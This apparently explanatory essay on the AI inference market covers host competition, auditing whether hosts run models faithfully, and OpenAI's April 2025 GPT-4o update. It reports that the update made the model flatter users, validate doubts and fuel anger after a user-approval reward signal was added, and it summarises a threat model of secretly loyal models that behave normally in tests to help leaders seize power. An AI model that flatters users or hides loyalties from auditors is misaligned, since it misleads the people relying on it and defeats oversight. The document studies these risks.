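By November 2024, 27 hosts had appeared on OpenRouter. The number reached 48 in April 2025 and 90 in December. These counts include any hosts that had since left. Most of the newcomers served open-weight models.

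Some models had many more hosts than others. In the 30 days to 6 December 2025, 14 open-weight models had at least ten hosts each, and a few had more than 20, but 137 had only one. Most closed models also had a single host, because their developers allowed no others. The number of hosts is also a poor guide to market shares, since a few of the 90 hosts could be handling most of the traffic.

Prices moved as one would expect in a competitive market. In a typical week, hosts changed 5.5% of their prices for open-weight models and 1.8% of those for closed models. Weighted by traffic, the shares were 10.5% and 0.9%.

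But competition was weaker than the number of hosts suggests. Some hosts charged several times as much as others for the same model, and faster service explained only part of the difference. Demirer and colleagues also estimate that a 10% price cut raised a host's traffic by only slightly more than 10%. If customers saw the hosts as interchangeable, even a small price cut should have won far more. The estimate relies on day-to-day price changes, so it may miss customers who take weeks to switch. Hosts of the same model can also differ in the quality of their answers, which gives customers a reason to stay with one they trust.

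In a 2026 version for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Demirer and colleagues report the same pattern of rapid entry and falling prices.

### Open-weight models are cheap and earn little

Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 models using an index that combines each model's scores on eight benchmarks. Open-weight models cost 85 to 91% less than closed models with the same index score, depending on which other features the comparison controlled for.

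Even so, customers mostly chose closed models in 2025. A chart by Demirer and colleagues shows open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rising from about 25% in January to 45% in August and falling back to 25% by December, although they write in their introduction that the share was consistently below 30%. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at about a third in late 2025, based on OpenRouter's internal records. To explain the preference for closed models, Demirer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may miss real differences in ability, or that buyers worry about privacy and customer support.

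Open-weight models' share of usage grew quickly in 2026. Chinese open-weight models went from a small fraction of OpenRouter's usage in March to more than half, according to *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026). The change was even faster on AI Gateway, a similar service run by the web hosting company Vercel. Open-weight models' share of tokens there rose from 11% in April to 36% in July (Vercel, *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%*, 2026) and 56% in August (Vaughan-Nichols, *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, 2026). The share is smaller among businesses more broadly, at 19% of usage in Menlo Ventures' enterprise AI report, *2026* (2026).

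Their share of spending is much lower everywhere:

| Where | When | Open-weight share of tokens or usage | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel's gateway | July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vercel's gateway | August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| Businesses, according to Menlo Ventures | 2026 | 19% | 4% |

Vaughan-Nichols calculated from the August figures that the average closed-model token cost 7.8 times as much as the average open-weight token. Unlike the estimate from Demirer and colleagues, this ratio does not adjust for the models' ability, so part of the difference comes from customers buying closed models for harder work.

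Menlo Ventures reports that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on access to models through programming interfaces (APIs). Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, but Vercel also found that Anthropic had a large share, collecting 65% of spending through Vercel's gateway in July on 30% of the tokens. Vercel calculates spending from list prices, so discounts could change the result somewhat.

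The most capable open-weight models have begun to earn more. Most of the growth in their share of Vercel's spending in July came from Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models.

### What OpenRouter's data leave out

OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew from 7.18 trillion tokens in November 2025 to 210 trillion one year later, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Yicai Global points out that these figures exclude what customers buy directly from developers or cloud companies, what companies run on their own machines, and consumer apps such as ChatGPT.

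Those omissions are large. *State of AI* (2025), by a16z, the venture capital firm that worked with OpenRouter on its usage study, puts OpenRouter's volume at just over a trillion tokens a day in late 2025, compared with about 8.6 trillion for OpenAI's API alone. OpenRouter's share of spending is also small. Asplund estimates that its revenue in July 2026 was running at $140 million a year. If all of that came from its standard 5.5% fee, customers were spending about $2.5 billion a year through it. Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses spend $177 billion on using AI, including applications.

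OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Many are startups and app developers, and they use a service whose main purpose is to make switching easy. A bank with a three-year contract for one developer's models can't switch as easily. OpenRouter's data therefore probably make the whole market look more competitive than it is. They are better evidence on the narrower question of whether many hosts can serve the same model.

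### How many efficient hosts a model can support

DeepSeek's service in February 2025 gives a rough measure of the minimum efficient scale for a large, sparse model. One decode group, with its share of the prefill machines, used about 250 GPUs and produced about 266,000 output tokens per second, or 161 billion a week. The number of hosts that could each fill such a group is then:

efficient hosts = tokens per week × share that are output tokens / 161 billion

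A batch combines only requests for the same model, so each model needs its own calculation. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* give the weekly tokens for early December 2026, but they combine input and output, and the calculation depends heavily on the split. In DeepSeek's service, 22% of tokens were output. For a coding agent that rereads its whole conversation at every step, the share may be only 1%. Menlo Ventures reports that agents account for 80% of OpenRouter's tokens. If 1% of those tokens and 22% of the rest are output, the overall output share is about 5%.

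| Model | Tokens per week on OpenRouter | Efficient hosts at 22% output | At 5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 77.8 trillion | 106 | 24 | 5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5.0 trillion | 7 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| GLM 5.3 | 3.7 trillion | 5 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| MiniMax M4, in its first week | 0.7 trillion | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

These numbers are probably too low, because hosts also have customers who don't come through OpenRouter and because the threshold has fallen since 2025, at least on the newest hardware. A third of a GB200 rack gets close to the lowest cost with a little over half the output of DeepSeek's group.

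So a very popular open-weight model could support a few dozen efficient hosts, and perhaps a hundred. The tenth most popular model could support a handful. A large model that few people use might not fill even one group, so the cheapest arrangement is a single host, often the developer itself. This pattern fits well with the 2025 counts by Demirer and colleagues, who found more than ten hosts for a few popular models and one for most of the others.

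A host below the threshold can still stay in business if prices are high enough. Two eight-GPU servers can run DeepSeek's model for about $1.36 per million output tokens, while the first hosts of Muse Spark Open, a model of similar size, charged $4.25. A small host could make money at that price, but not if larger hosts cut their prices close to their own costs.

Smaller models have a much lower threshold. Llama 3 70B needs only seven GPUs and 136 simultaneous requests, so even an unpopular model of that size could have several efficient hosts.

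The hardware needed is a tiny part of the world's supply. At $350,000 per eight-GPU server, a 96-GPU cluster costs $4.2 million. DeepSeek's service ran on about 1,800 GPUs on average. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s, so DeepSeek's GPUs would be about 0.012% of that total. Even the 210 trillion tokens that OpenRouter handled in one week in November would take only about 70,000 GPUs at DeepSeek's 2025 rate, or less than 0.5% of the world's supply.

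Economies of scale in inference therefore leave room for many hosts of a popular model. Although they are a strong reason to run models in data centers, they do little to explain why a few firms earn most of the money.

### Training costs and closed weights

The savings from sharing a machine run out after several thousand simultaneous users, but the cost of training per token keeps falling as usage grows. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop. If customers use it for 1,000 trillion tokens, development adds $1 to the cost of every million tokens. At 10,000 trillion, it adds 10 cents. A developer with many customers thus has a large advantage over one with few.

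Menlo Ventures estimates that AI use brings in $1.70 for every dollar spent on training, which implies that training costs about $100 billion a year. That expense probably helps explain why the number of closed-model developers on OpenRouter stayed at ten from April to December 2025 while new hosts kept joining.

A company that hosts an open-weight model pays none of the development cost, but it needs the developer's permission to host a closed model. Developers give that permission to very few companies, mainly the large cloud providers. Demirer and colleagues found that hosts of the same closed model charge nearly the same price, probably because their contracts with the developer require it. Extra hosts can therefore make a closed model more reliable, but they do little to lower its price.

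### Chips, ownership and steady traffic

Epoch AI estimates that five companies hold 71% of the world's AI computing power. But small hosts need so few chips that the remaining 29% would be enough for more than 15,000 groups of chips the size of DeepSeek's. Several of the five companies also rent their chips to anyone who pays.

The danger for small hosts is that chip rents could rise. Dylan Patel argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can outbid everyone else for new capacity because their models earn so much per chip. A host that sells cheap tokens from an open-weight model has no such margin. If rents doubled, its costs would nearly double, while a competitor that had bought its chips or signed a long contract would pay the same.

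Owning chips can also be cheaper than renting them in normal times. A $350,000 server that lasts four years costs about $1.40 per GPU-hour including electricity, compared with the $2 rent that DeepSeek assumed. The $1.40 excludes buildings, staff and interest, so the true saving is smaller. Buying also requires about $11 million up front for 250 GPUs, and a buyer who has to replace them after two years would have done better to rent. Buying therefore favors companies with cheap capital and confidence in future demand, which are often large.

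Steadier traffic gives large hosts only a modest advantage. If requests arrive independently, the number in progress typically varies by about its square root, which is 10% for 100 conversations but less than 1% for the 12,700 in one of DeepSeek's groups. A host that has reached efficient scale therefore needs very little spare capacity for random variation. The daily cycle is a bigger problem, because most customers in one region sleep at the same time, but filling the idle hours saved DeepSeek much less than large batches did.

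### Reaching the customer

Even the most efficient host can lack customers if developers supply models through their own products. Google can put Gemini into its products, and OpenAI and Anthropic sell coding tools that run on their own models. A customer who buys a developer's tool usually gets the developer's model with it, so outside hosts cannot compete for that traffic. Menlo Ventures estimates that spending on coding agents from the leading developers grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while the rest of the coding market reached $10 billion.

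Aggregators partly make up for this by giving a new host immediate access to customers. A developer who uses OpenRouter can move to another host without writing new code, and OpenRouter can choose the host automatically by price or speed. But hosts also become dependent on OpenRouter. Demirer and colleagues knew of no other aggregator with substantial business use in 2025, although Vercel's gateway now handles tens of trillions of tokens a month. An aggregator that owns no GPUs could still shift a lot of traffic by changing how it ranks hosts.

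### Developers that keep their best models

Competition among hosts depends on developers continuing to release the weights of good models. Meta has become more selective about which weights it releases. In 2024 it released those of Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model at the time. In October 2026 it introduced Muse Wonder, its most capable model, without releasing the weights. Three days later it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a less capable model. Patience (2026) writes in *Patience on AI* that Meta now has "one model to sell and one to give away". OpenAI had already taken this approach in August 2025, when it released the open-weight GPT-OSS models and sold access to the much stronger GPT-5.

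It is too early to call this a general trend. DeepSeek released the weights of V4-Pro, its largest V4 model, and Moonshot did the same with the even larger Kimi K3. The best open-weight models have stayed only a few months behind the best closed ones, but only a small number of developers keep them that close. Vercel's figures for open-weight models through July cover just four developers: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. All four are Chinese, and all both release their models' weights and serve the models to customers themselves.

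These companies have a financial reason to become more restrictive, because they pay for the training and other hosts can then undercut them on the same model. Yicai Global notes that Chinese developers still struggle to turn their large share of traffic into revenue. If these developers stopped releasing their best models, hosts could keep serving the ones already released, but customers would probably not stay for long. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models on Vercel's gateway have a "half-life" of six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old.

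### An early argument for concentration

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek and the policy researcher Jai Vipra described the market at the time as fiercely competitive, but saw economies of scale and scope that could reduce the number of firms. The economies of scale arise because training has a high fixed cost, while serving one more customer is cheap. There are also economies of scope, since a single general model can do many jobs and its developer can spread the cost over many markets.

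They had two main worries about competition. One was that the market might "tip", meaning that a firm with a small lead attracts more users, learns from their data, improves its model and pulls further ahead until nobody can catch up. The other was vertical integration, in which a company that controls chips or cloud services uses them to favor its own models.

The argument about scale has held up well for model developers. According to Menlo Ventures, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 88% of business spending on model APIs in 2025 and 95% in 2026. But the argument doesn't describe hosts of open-weight models, which don't pay for training and more than tripled in number in about a year.

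The evidence on scope is weaker. In 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that no model led in every kind of use, although Google's models together led in just over half the categories. A developer can also succeed without a broad range of products. According to Vercel, Anthropic has no very cheap model, so its customers have to go elsewhere for simple work, yet it earns more on the gateway than all other developers combined.

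No company had gained lasting dominance of the market by late 2026. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share of OpenRouter's tokens at different points in 2025, and DeepSeek led in late 2026. On 30 November, OpenRouter users spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time that year, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026), although one day's figures don't establish a lasting change.

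Customers also switch easily. In July 2026, three in five of the larger teams on Vercel's gateway changed at least a quarter of their mix of models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned that month after a three-week suspension under export controls. Its traffic recovered almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it were new to it, so many earlier users had apparently moved to other models.

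Turnover among models can exaggerate turnover among firms. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60% of its traffic, and none of them had existed in February. But when Anthropic released a new version of its Sonnet model, it mostly took traffic from the previous Sonnet, so Anthropic kept the customers. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu 2026) lists models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi, StepFun and Tencent as the top five in early October 2026. Two months later, Xiaomi and StepFun had dropped out of the top ten, but DeepSeek, Z.ai and Tencent still had models in the top five. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had lost about two thirds of its traffic, but a newer version of the same model had taken first place.

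Open-weight traffic has also become less evenly divided. Aubakirova and colleagues found in late 2025 that no open-weight model had more than a quarter of open-weight tokens, and took this as a sign of a lasting move toward variety. A year later, one DeepSeek model had 31% of all tokens on OpenRouter, including closed models' tokens.

Vertical integration has not decided market share so far. Google controls more of the supply chain than any other developer, from chips to finished products, but its share of business API spending fell from 21% to 9% in Menlo Ventures' figures. Anthropic's share rose from 40% to 55%, even though it rents much of its computing power from companies that also sell competing models.

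The market could still tip through money rather than user data. The developer with the best model earns the most, so it can buy the most chips and do the largest training runs for its next model. Patel's forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic will take a growing share of new computing capacity is based on this kind of advantage. But Google's fall shows that a large supply of chips is not enough. A developer with far less money can also win a lot of traffic, as DeepSeek did, though not much of the spending.

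## The same open-weight model at different hosts: who sets its behavior

Popular open-weight models have more than ten hosts each, all selling the model under the same name. But every host runs its own copy with its own software and settings, and can also put instructions or filters between the customer and the model. Two customers who choose the same model at different hosts can therefore get noticeably different behavior.

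### How much hosts differ

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He et al., 2026) examines 29 hosts of open-weight models from the DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, GLM and MiniMax families in the last quarter of 2025. The data came from AI Ping, a Chinese gateway that passes requests on to competing hosts, much like OpenRouter. Several of the researchers work for AI Ping, which has an interest in showing that the choice of host matters.

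For popular models, most hosts charged within 5% of the developer's own price. Speed varied much more than price, and the developer's own service was not always the fastest. Some hosts set lower limits on text length than others, which rules them out for customers with longer documents. Some reported failed requests as successes with an empty reply, so a customer's program could not detect the failure. The share of very slow responses ranged from under 0.3% at some busy hosts to almost 5% at others, although Li and colleagues do not publish the time limit they used to classify a response as very slow.

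They also calculate that choosing among hosts cut the cost of about 1.5 million requests to Qwen3-32B by 37.8% compared with the official price. But they did not measure answer quality or check whether hosts ran the developer's released weights, so their data cannot show whether a cheap host was more efficient or was running a degraded version.

*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured quality by sending the same test questions to competing hosts through one aggregator. For most models, the hosts' scores were within a few points of each other. The big exception was Llama 3.3 70B on 150 school-level math problems from the GSM8K benchmark. DeepInfra's version solved 96% of them at $0.21 per million tokens, while Cloudflare's solved 56% at $1.27. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Cloudflare's version scored 78% and the best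 host 84%, so a customer who checked only general knowledge could easily have missed the much larger gap in math.

Across 21 combinations of model and test, hosts with higher prices were consistently faster, but price was almost unrelated to accuracy. In smaller tests on 18 combinations, the cheapest host scored more than five points below the best host in five cases, and the most expensive host did so in three. He and colleagues could not determine the causes from outside. A low score could come from lower precision, a software error, the settings or the aggregator itself.

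### What a host can change

Li and colleagues name several ways in which a host can change a model's behavior while keeping its name. The main ones have very different effects on the host's costs:

| What the host changes | Effect on the customer | Effect on the host's costs |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | Fewer bits per weight can make answers less accurate | Large saving |
| Routing | A different model answers some of the requests | Large saving if that model is smaller |
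| Context limit | The model cannot use long texts in full | Saving, because long texts need large KV caches |
| Sampling settings | Answers become more or less varied | Little direct effect |
| Chat template | The model may misread the conversation or misuse tools | Little direct effect |
| System prompt | Added instructions change the tone, the topics or what the model refuses | Slight extra cost |
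| Filters | The host blocks some prompts or answers | Extra cost |
| Logging | Answers stay the same, but the host keeps a record | Slight extra cost |

Sampling settings control how the software picks each token from the probabilities the model calculates. A higher "temperature", for example, gives unlikely tokens a better chance. The chat template is the markup that turns a series of messages into the single text the model reads.

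Hosts run the same open-weight model differently. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examined 36 services offering Qwen3.8-27B or Google's Gemma 4 31B on OpenRouter. Eight used weights of about four bits, six ignored the temperature the customer requested, and two added their own system prompt. Nine did not state their precision.

Lower precision is the most tempting way to save money because the host can still truthfully say that it runs the named model. At four bits per weight, Llama 3 70B takes 35 gigabytes of an H100's memory instead of 70, so the GPU has room for about 137 conversations of 1,000 tokens instead of 30. In the idealized calculation, the cost falls from $0.45 to about $0.10 per million tokens. Small hosts have the most to gain, because a host that already spreads the model over three GPUs and fills their memory has room for a large batch without lower precision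 and saves only about 17%.

Price competition presses hosts to cut costs in ways that change a model's behavior, mainly through precision, routing and context limits. But He and colleagues' results suggest that price is a poor way to identify the hosts that have done this. A host may charge less because its batches are full, and a model may behave differently at an expensive host because the host made a mistake.

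Honest mistakes and seemingly harmless software choices can affect a model's behavior as much as cost cutting. According to *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), switching among five inference programs changed one model's GSM8K score by up to 16.6 points, even though the weights, precision, settings and hardware stayed the same. It also changed the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, by 8.9 points. Some of these changes came from default settings that a host could correct, and others from small numerical differences caused by the optimizations that let a host serve many users.

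These results, from *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), are extreme. The study found that the choice of program changed the ranking of models in only one of 20 comparisons. Still, the jailbreak result means a host can unintentionally make a model easier to misuse.

### Testing a host from outside

A customer cannot inspect a host's machines but can compare the host's answers with those of the original weights. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical way to do this. An auditor collects many answers to the same prompts from the host and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same source.

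Suppose the prompt is "Name a color", and the auditor collects ten answers from each side:

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted copy | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Host | 9 | 1 | 0 |

All of the host's answers are correct, so an accuracy test would find nothing wrong. But two answers from the trusted copy match 31% of the time, two from the host 80%, and one from each 48%. Gao and colleagues' measure of distance combines these figures:

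distance = match within trusted copy + match within host − 2 × match between them

The distance here is 0.31 + 0.80 − 2 × 0.48, or about 0.15. To see whether that could be chance, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle all 20 answers into two random groups of ten and recalculate the distance. 17% of shuffles give a distance at least as large, so the evidence is too weak to accuse the host.

A real test uses more prompts and longer answers. Gao and colleagues compare longer answers by counting the positions where two texts have the same token. If each word is one token, "the cat sat down" and "the cat lay down" match in three of four positions. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected models with lower precision or a hidden watermark 77.4% of the time in the median case, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

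In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine hosts, covering four Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, including all four from Perplexity. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Three sample answers from Perplexity's version to one prompt gave the same publisher and year for a book, while the original's answers varied more. A lower temperature could explain this, but the test does not identify causes. Together AI, which passed every test, was co-founded by Percy Liang, a member of the research team. The team did not share the work with any host before publishing it.

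Each test cost less than a dollar in fees to the host, but the auditor also needs a way to run the original model. The test shows only that the host's answers differ from the original model's, and different answers are not necessarily worse. It does poorly at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, although that difference rarely matters to customers.

A bigger problem is deciding which differences are acceptable. Mei and colleagues report that even Qwen's developer penalizes repetition in its own service, so a strict comparison with the raw weights could flag the developer itself. *AgentProv* (2026) finds that system prompts added by hosts also cause text-based tests to flag honest hosts, and proposes testing the model's choice of tools instead of its text.

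Mei and colleagues adjusted Gao and colleagues' test to tolerate ordinary differences in settings, but the test could then no longer detect a host that answered 10% of 200 requests with another model. Their own method calculates how improbable each answer would be coming from the named model. It then corrects for any shift that affects all the answers, such as one caused by a different temperature, and counts the answers that are still very improbable. With 200 requests, this method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases.

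When the answers were long, the test almost never detected an older Qwen model of the same size running on the developer's own platform, although it detected the same model from another provider 69% of the time. Services with four-bit weights also passed when the answers were short. But a host that replaces the model for only 10% of requests can save at most 10% of its computing costs, so cheating on that scale is not very profitable.

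A dishonest host could also recognize the test prompts and use the advertised model only for those, which *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls benchmark evasion. Test prompts are harder to recognize when they look like ordinary ones.

Stricter checks need the host's cooperation, and a customer cannot force an unwilling host to adopt them. Inference software chooses tokens using random numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. *DiFR* (2025) points out that if the host and the auditor use the same seed, the output becomes almost fully predictable, which leaves a host much less room to cheat. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes cryptographic checks on a small share of requests, which reduced throughput by less than 1%.

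### Checks by the developer

A developer has its own reasons to care how hosts run its model, because customers may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot AI began publishing tests of hosts after users complained about Kimi K2's tool calls. Agents depend on tool calls, which are the model's requests to run another program, such as a web search.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service. It measures how closely they agree on when to use a tool, and how often the tool calls have the correct format. The results for the September 2025 version of Kimi K2, which Moonshot tested that November, included:

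| Host or software | Tool calls | Correct format | Agreement with Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | 1,274 | 100% | |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% | at least 80% |
| vLLM, the free software | 1,325 | 76% | at least 80% |
| Together AI | 1,266 | 72% | at least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 70% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84% | 51% |

Moonshot set the passing score for agreement at 80%, because repeated runs of its own service agreed with each other only 84% of the time on average. Two of the 12 outside hosts scored below 80%. Four others passed on agreement but formatted only 72 to 73% of their tool calls correctly. Those scores are close to vLLM's, so these hosts may have used standard software without Moonshot's recommended step of forcing the output into the required format. A host's results for one model are also a poor guide to its results for another. DeepInfra formatted every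 call correctly in this test but only 87% of them with Kimi K2 Thinking.

Moonshot's service worked well partly because of its software, not just the model's weights. The software automatically converted the labels of earlier tool calls to the form the model expects, and Moonshot had to advise other hosts to do the same. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to reproduce Moonshot's near-perfect results and recommends copies of the model with updated chat templates.

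Moonshot later released a broader set of six checks along with Kimi K2.6. The full set takes about 15 hours to run on two eight-GPU servers. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that wrong sampling settings had caused a significant share of the unexpected benchmark scores. Moonshot responded by locking those settings in its own service for models that reason before they answer, so customers there have less choice than they would if they ran their own copy. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models and plans a public ranking.

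These checks are useful, and anyone can rerun part of the tool-call test because Moonshot published half of the test requests. But Moonshot competes with the hosts it tests and uses its own service as the standard. A public ranking would give Moonshot some influence over how other companies run its models, even though it cannot change their copies.

### What open weights secure

With open weights, an auditor can compare a host's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model. Outsiders have no such copy of a closed model, so they can only compare its answers with earlier ones or with those from another authorized host.

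Open weights also let customers switch to another host of the same model. He et al. tested this with Llama 3.3 70B in a 36-hour experiment with 12 hosts. Their program started with a host that charged $1.04 per million tokens, tested cheaper hosts using questions with known answers, and moved to one that charged $0.21. Overall accuracy was 88%, and the total cost, including the tests, fell by 57%.

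A customer can also keep using an old version if some host still offers it. Li and colleagues found that customers still used Qwen2.5-72B after newer Qwen models came out. They suggest this is because companies stick with a version they have already tested in their own products.

But a customer can switch hosts only if another host offers the same model, and most open-weight models on OpenRouter had only one host in late 2025. The customer could rent GPUs instead, but the cost per token would be much higher unless it had enough traffic to fill a batch. Compatibility also limits the choice. Li and colleagues tested the software of 18 hosts and found that, for each model, an average of 12.2 accepted requests in OpenAI's format but only 3.6 accepted Anthropic's. People who use a model through an application usually cannot choose the host at all.

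A host can change how it serves an open-weight model without announcing it, so a check of the host can soon be out of date. When He and colleagues repeated their measurements after 13 days, the cheapest host that met their standards had changed in 4 of 17 cases. Most of the changes were due to availability, but in one case the host's accuracy had dropped.

Open weights also do not protect the customer's privacy. AI Ping's logs recorded the timing and length of requests and, for some, the type of task. Hosts can keep full conversations, and customers cannot tell whether they do by comparing answers.

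## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: one change for every user

People who use a closed model through its developer's own app get only the version the developer chooses, whereas a customer who dislikes how one host runs an open-weight model can look for another host. In April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in a way that made it flatter users, and withdrew the change within days.

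### How the model learned to flatter

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. The model first learns from examples of good answers. It then writes its own answers, and OpenAI scores them with several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

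The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them, so this signal can reward sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery or agreement. The update also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of past chats. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

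An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer three points above a flattering one, and each of three new signals scores the flattering answer three points higher. If OpenAI adds one new signal with 20% of the total weight, the honest answer still scores 1.8 points higher overall. If it adds all three at 20% each, the main signal has only 40% of the weight, and the flattering answer scores 0.6 points higher. Testing the new signals one at a time would not reveal the problem. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and its changes to memory and data may have worked differently.

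According to OpenAI, the model not only complimented users but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that it endorsed harmful ideas.

### What the tests missed

The update mostly did well on OpenAI's automated tests of math, coding, chat and personality. The company's safety tests focused on harm that a malicious user might try to cause, but also covered sensitive topics such as suicide and health. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behavior already discouraged it.

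OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The results were positive, but the trial was badly suited to detecting the problem because it largely measured users' approval, which the new reward signal had trained the model to win.

The clearest warning came from expert testers inside the company, some of whom said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Some also worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway because trial users liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

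The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm without retraining. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI did not estimate in either of its accounts of the update how many of them used the new version, or how many acted on its advice.

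### Removal, return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after many users protested. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that some people had become attached to GPT-4o, which was known for its people-pleasing style. Some subscribers also told OpenAI that they needed more time to move their work to another model. One could fairly criticize OpenAI for giving users' approval too much weight in the April update and then not enough when it removed the model.

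The final retirement was more gradual. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that newer models offered controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure is a share of all users, it may understate demand, because people on the free plan could not choose the model.

Business and education customers could still use GPT-4o in custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose, until 3 April 2026. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that existing conversations moved to newer models by default. Other versions of GPT-4o stayed available to developers through OpenAI's API.

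### Why an error and its repair spread equally fast

ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's machines, so when OpenAI replaces the model's weights, every user gets the new model without installing anything. The April update therefore took about a day to reach everyone, and so did its withdrawal. Users could not refuse either change. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user asked for a log of changes before each update and a way to defer or decline it.

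Once people download a model, its developer can't harm it with a bad update or repair its faults. If OpenAI had released the April version as an open-weight model, people would have adopted it gradually, and reviewers could have compared it with the old one first. But OpenAI could not have recalled it, and many people would probably have kept it, since the trial users liked the flattering version.

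Economies of scale only partly explain why everyone has to use the same version. Batching is a reason to put thousands of people on the same weights, but not 500 million. If 0.1% of 500 million people used GPT-4o each day, and each got 20 answers of 500 tokens at 43 tokens per second, the model would be generating about 1,300 answers at once on average. In SemiAnalysis' tests of DeepSeek-R1, batches smaller than that brought most of the savings. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, so it may be more expensive to run, but it probably still had enough users at the end to fill a fairly large batch.

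OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o for a different reason, to focus on the models most people use. Old models also need maintenance and safety testing, and OpenAI has limited computing power. A specialist host might still have run the model for a loyal group of customers, as some do with old open-weight models. Nobody else could do this for ChatGPT's GPT-4o, because its weights were closed.

### From a bad update to a seizure of power

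A company that can change a model for hundreds of millions of people by accident could also do so deliberately. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the most extreme possibility, in which someone uses AI to seize power. It argues that anyone who wants to seize power today needs the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems capable enough to replace these people would remove this obstacle.

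They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems that openly obey only that leader. The leaders of an AI company could train secretly loyal models, which would behave normally in tests but serve those leaders when it mattered. Or a small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them for weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

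Central control over behavior matters most for secret loyalties. Government departments, armies and companies might all use the same model, so one hidden change could reach them all. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, they could pass the loyalty on to later models.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to set and enforce rules against such misuse, including misuse by their own senior staff. They also recommend audits for secret loyalties and want developers to share their most capable systems with several independent groups. They argue that governments should supervise the leading developers more closely, adopt principles for their own use of AI, and buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers.

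Concern about concentrated power is common among experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 of them in late 2025. On average, those who assessed "power centralization" put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 18%, or 11% if companies and governments took practical steps against it. These estimates cover more than the risk of a coup, because the category also includes unequal sharing of AI's benefits, and a financial loss of more than $100 billion would count as a catastrophe.

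### Whether a few operators are easier to correct

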